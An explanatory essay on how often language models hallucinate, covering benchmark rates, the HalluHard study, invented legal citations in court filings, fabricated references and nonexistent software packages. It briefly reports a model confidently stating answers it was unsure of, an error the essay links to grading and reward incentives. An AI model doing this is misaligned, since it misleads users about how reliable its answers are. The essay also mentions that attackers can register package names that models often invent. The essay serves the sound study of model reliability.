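A year earlier, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, answered 53% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. Carbon's share of wrong answers was about 36 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but its share of right answers was only about six points higher, so most of the improvement seems to have come from declining to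 answer more often. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that most models could answer, which lowered most scores.

Models released at about the same time also differ widely. In *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) lists June 2026 rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of these models lack many facts, so the gaps probably have more to do with how developers trained them to respond when unsure than with how much they know. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page that month was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small knows few of the answers, and it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

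Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These figures don't show a steady decline in errors. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, according to a summary by hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It also had the lowest share of wrong answers, 12.1%, on a harder test in 12 languages, with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language.

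In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If Anthropic is right that the model was unsure, these errors resemble the ones that grading and reward can encourage.

These rankings go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days of each other.

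### The same answers, different rates

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 16% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 25% |

The last row shows Artificial Analysis's measure, on which model A is three times as bad as model B. The row above is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have just received, and there model B is three times as bad as model A. Both rates are correct, but converting one into the other requires knowing how many questions the model got right.

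The error rate for long answers depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. If a response contains 20 claims and one is false, the rate is 5% per claim and 100% per response. OpenAI has published both rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, using prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On HalluHard, a test that academic researchers built to be difficult, the same model had an error rate of 53.8%.

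### Conversations with cited sources

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

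A third model, GPT-5-mini, judges the answers. In the first three fields, it extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist as described, or if the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a sentence that cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time.

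For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist and marks the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds one. The table gives the rates in percent for some of the models.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
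| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 46.0 | 55.7 | 77.3 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 95.3 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 31.7 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 76.8 | 85.1 |

Web search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. With search, Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases, but both differences are small enough to be chance. Products built for lawyers, which also combine a language model with a search of legal documents, still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

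For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source failed. Subtracting that from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source which didn't support them:

| Model | Source doesn't exist as described | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
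| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but it barely changed how often GPT-5.2 misreported a real source. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which a model can read. A model that can find a paper but can't read it has to fill in the details from what such papers usually contain. This would produce claims that fit the field and the title but not the paper, although the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

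These rates would be misleading as estimates of how many of the models' statements are false. Under the judge's instructions for legal questions, which are similar to those for research and medicine, a source counts as nonexistent if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year, and a claim counts as unsupported if the source supports only part of it. Some of the failed claims are therefore true statements with a faulty or misplaced citation. Someone checking a legal brief would still want to know about these errors, but not all of them are confabulations.

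The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge's decisions matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these cases are hard for people too. Because the judge and the students disagreed about support for about one claim in eight, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but the drop from 84% to 30% with search is much too large to be explained by the judge's errors. The researchers did not report a comparable check for the other fields in the comparison, so the judge's accuracy on medicine and law is less certain.

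### Real subjects that few people write about

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 350 short questions, to find out when models invent an answer and when they abstain. Some questions are about real but little-known artworks and research papers. One, for example, is about the dimensions of "Surface 6" by the painter Abir Karmakar. Others use the same wording for works that the researchers made up, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte.

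Models gave more false answers about the little-known works than about the invented ones, for which they abstained more often. If confabulation depended only on how little a model knew, the invented works would have produced more false answers. The researchers suggest that real but obscure works leave enough traces in the training text for a model to attempt an answer. The familiar-name features in Claude and Gemma could be the mechanism.

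The difference might also come from the names. A model could learn that titles and personal names invented for a test tend to sound a certain way, and abstain for that reason. Using the names of real but unpublished paintings would rule this out.

The theory of singletons predicts errors about an obscure painting's dimensions, but not that a model will answer more readily about a real painting than an imaginary one.

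Programming errors also depend on how much text there is about a subject. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 28.7% in Python, which is very widely used, but 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates were 20.0% in Python, 23.3% in Elixir and 29.3% in Scala. This fits the frequency threshold that Pan and colleagues found for learning facts, but the questions for each language may not have been equally difficult.

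Random sampling of tokens explains very little of the overall error rate. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% when it always picked the most probable token and 59.6% at a setting that allows ordinary variation. Guesses and firmly learned errors should both produce similar rates at the two settings. If a model rates many dates as equally likely, the top-ranked one is no more likely to be right than one picked at random.

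### Errors that return later in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues suggest that models base later answers partly on their own earlier mistakes. A false reference becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and training on text prediction tends to favor citing it again because documents often cite the same sources repeatedly.

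To check this, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answers to research questions reappeared later. For GPT-5.2, 34 of 166 did (about 20%), compared with 10 of 256 (about 4%) for Claude Opus 4.5. The other models they counted fell between 3% and 13%. For most models, this repetition is too rare to explain much of the rise. Follow-up questions also tend to be more specific than opening ones, which makes them harder to answer from memory. The study could have separated these causes by asking the same follow-up after a corrected first answer.

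In programming, error rates fell as conversations went on. The researchers noticed that these conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves the model less to invent.

### Court cases that never happened

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material invented by AI. In most of them, the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. In a few, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 in 2025. The total reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. Between May and October, the list grew by an average of about five cases a day.

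These numbers can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants now write with the help of AI, how many false citations go unnoticed, or how many lawyers catch them before filing. The increase could come from wider use of chatbots or from opponents and judges checking citations more carefully, even if the models had improved. The list also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, but it takes a lawyer some time to show that a filing misstates a real case.

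Individual cases are more useful than error rates for studying causes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York about an injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* and *Estate of Durden v. KLM Royal Dutch Airlines*. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, which contained more false citations. The judge fined them $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared falsely on an opinion.

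Each of these case names has the standard form of a personal claim against a company, and each company is a real airline, as the question required, so the names are clearly not random guesses from all possible case names. Most of the parts are right, but the combinations are false. The surnames look arbitrary, much like the dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. In other cases, invented opinions have named real judges. In a January 2026 ruling reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins warned that such opinions could damage the reputations of the judges they name.

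A filing records only one answer, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have invented a different case each time the lawyers repeated their question, which would suggest guessing, or cited *Varghese* every time. The record also doesn't show whether ChatGPT had learned a real precedent that it failed to produce.

### References and software packages

Invented references also appear in scientific papers. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were around 1% of all the papers accepted. GPTZero said many of the references combined or slightly changed the titles, author lists or links of real publications. The company has a commercial interest in finding invented references, but others can easily check whether a cited paper exists.

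An earlier experiment tested whether models answer consistently about the references they invent. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), asked models for references on a topic and then asked repeatedly who had written each one. The models often named the right authors for real publications, but often gave a different list each time for invented ones. A false reference can therefore combine a title that follows a learned pattern for the topic with author names chosen arbitrarily on each attempt.

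Software packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that programmers install by name, offer better evidence about repetition. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. The researchers then reran a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never reappeared.

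If a model had a 50% chance of producing a name on each run, the name would come back in all ten runs only about once in 1,000 sets of ten (0.5¹⁰). So most of the names that always returned must have had a very high probability, and the model seems to have learned them. The names that never returned look like guesses, and only these would be confabulations under the narrow definition used by Farquhar and colleagues. The split also matters for security, because an attacker can register a package under a name that models often invent and fill it with harmful code.

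Part of the explanation may be that package names are easy to extrapolate. Fan and colleagues illustrate one kind of programming error with a call to "read_jsonl" in pandas, a Python library for handling data. The function doesn't exist, but pandas does have "read_json" and "read_csv", and JSONL is a real file format. The pandas developers would probably have chosen the same name for such a function. Spracklen and colleagues also found that nearly 9% of the invented Python packages had the names of real JavaScript packages. In those cases the models used a real package name in the wrong language, which is closer to misapplying a fact than to guessing.

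But a false package name may also recur because the model copied it from its training data, for example from a popular tutorial that misspelled a package or referred to one that the tutorial's author never published. Someone with access to the training corpus could check this in minutes by searching for the name. For the commercial models that most people use, only the developers can do that.
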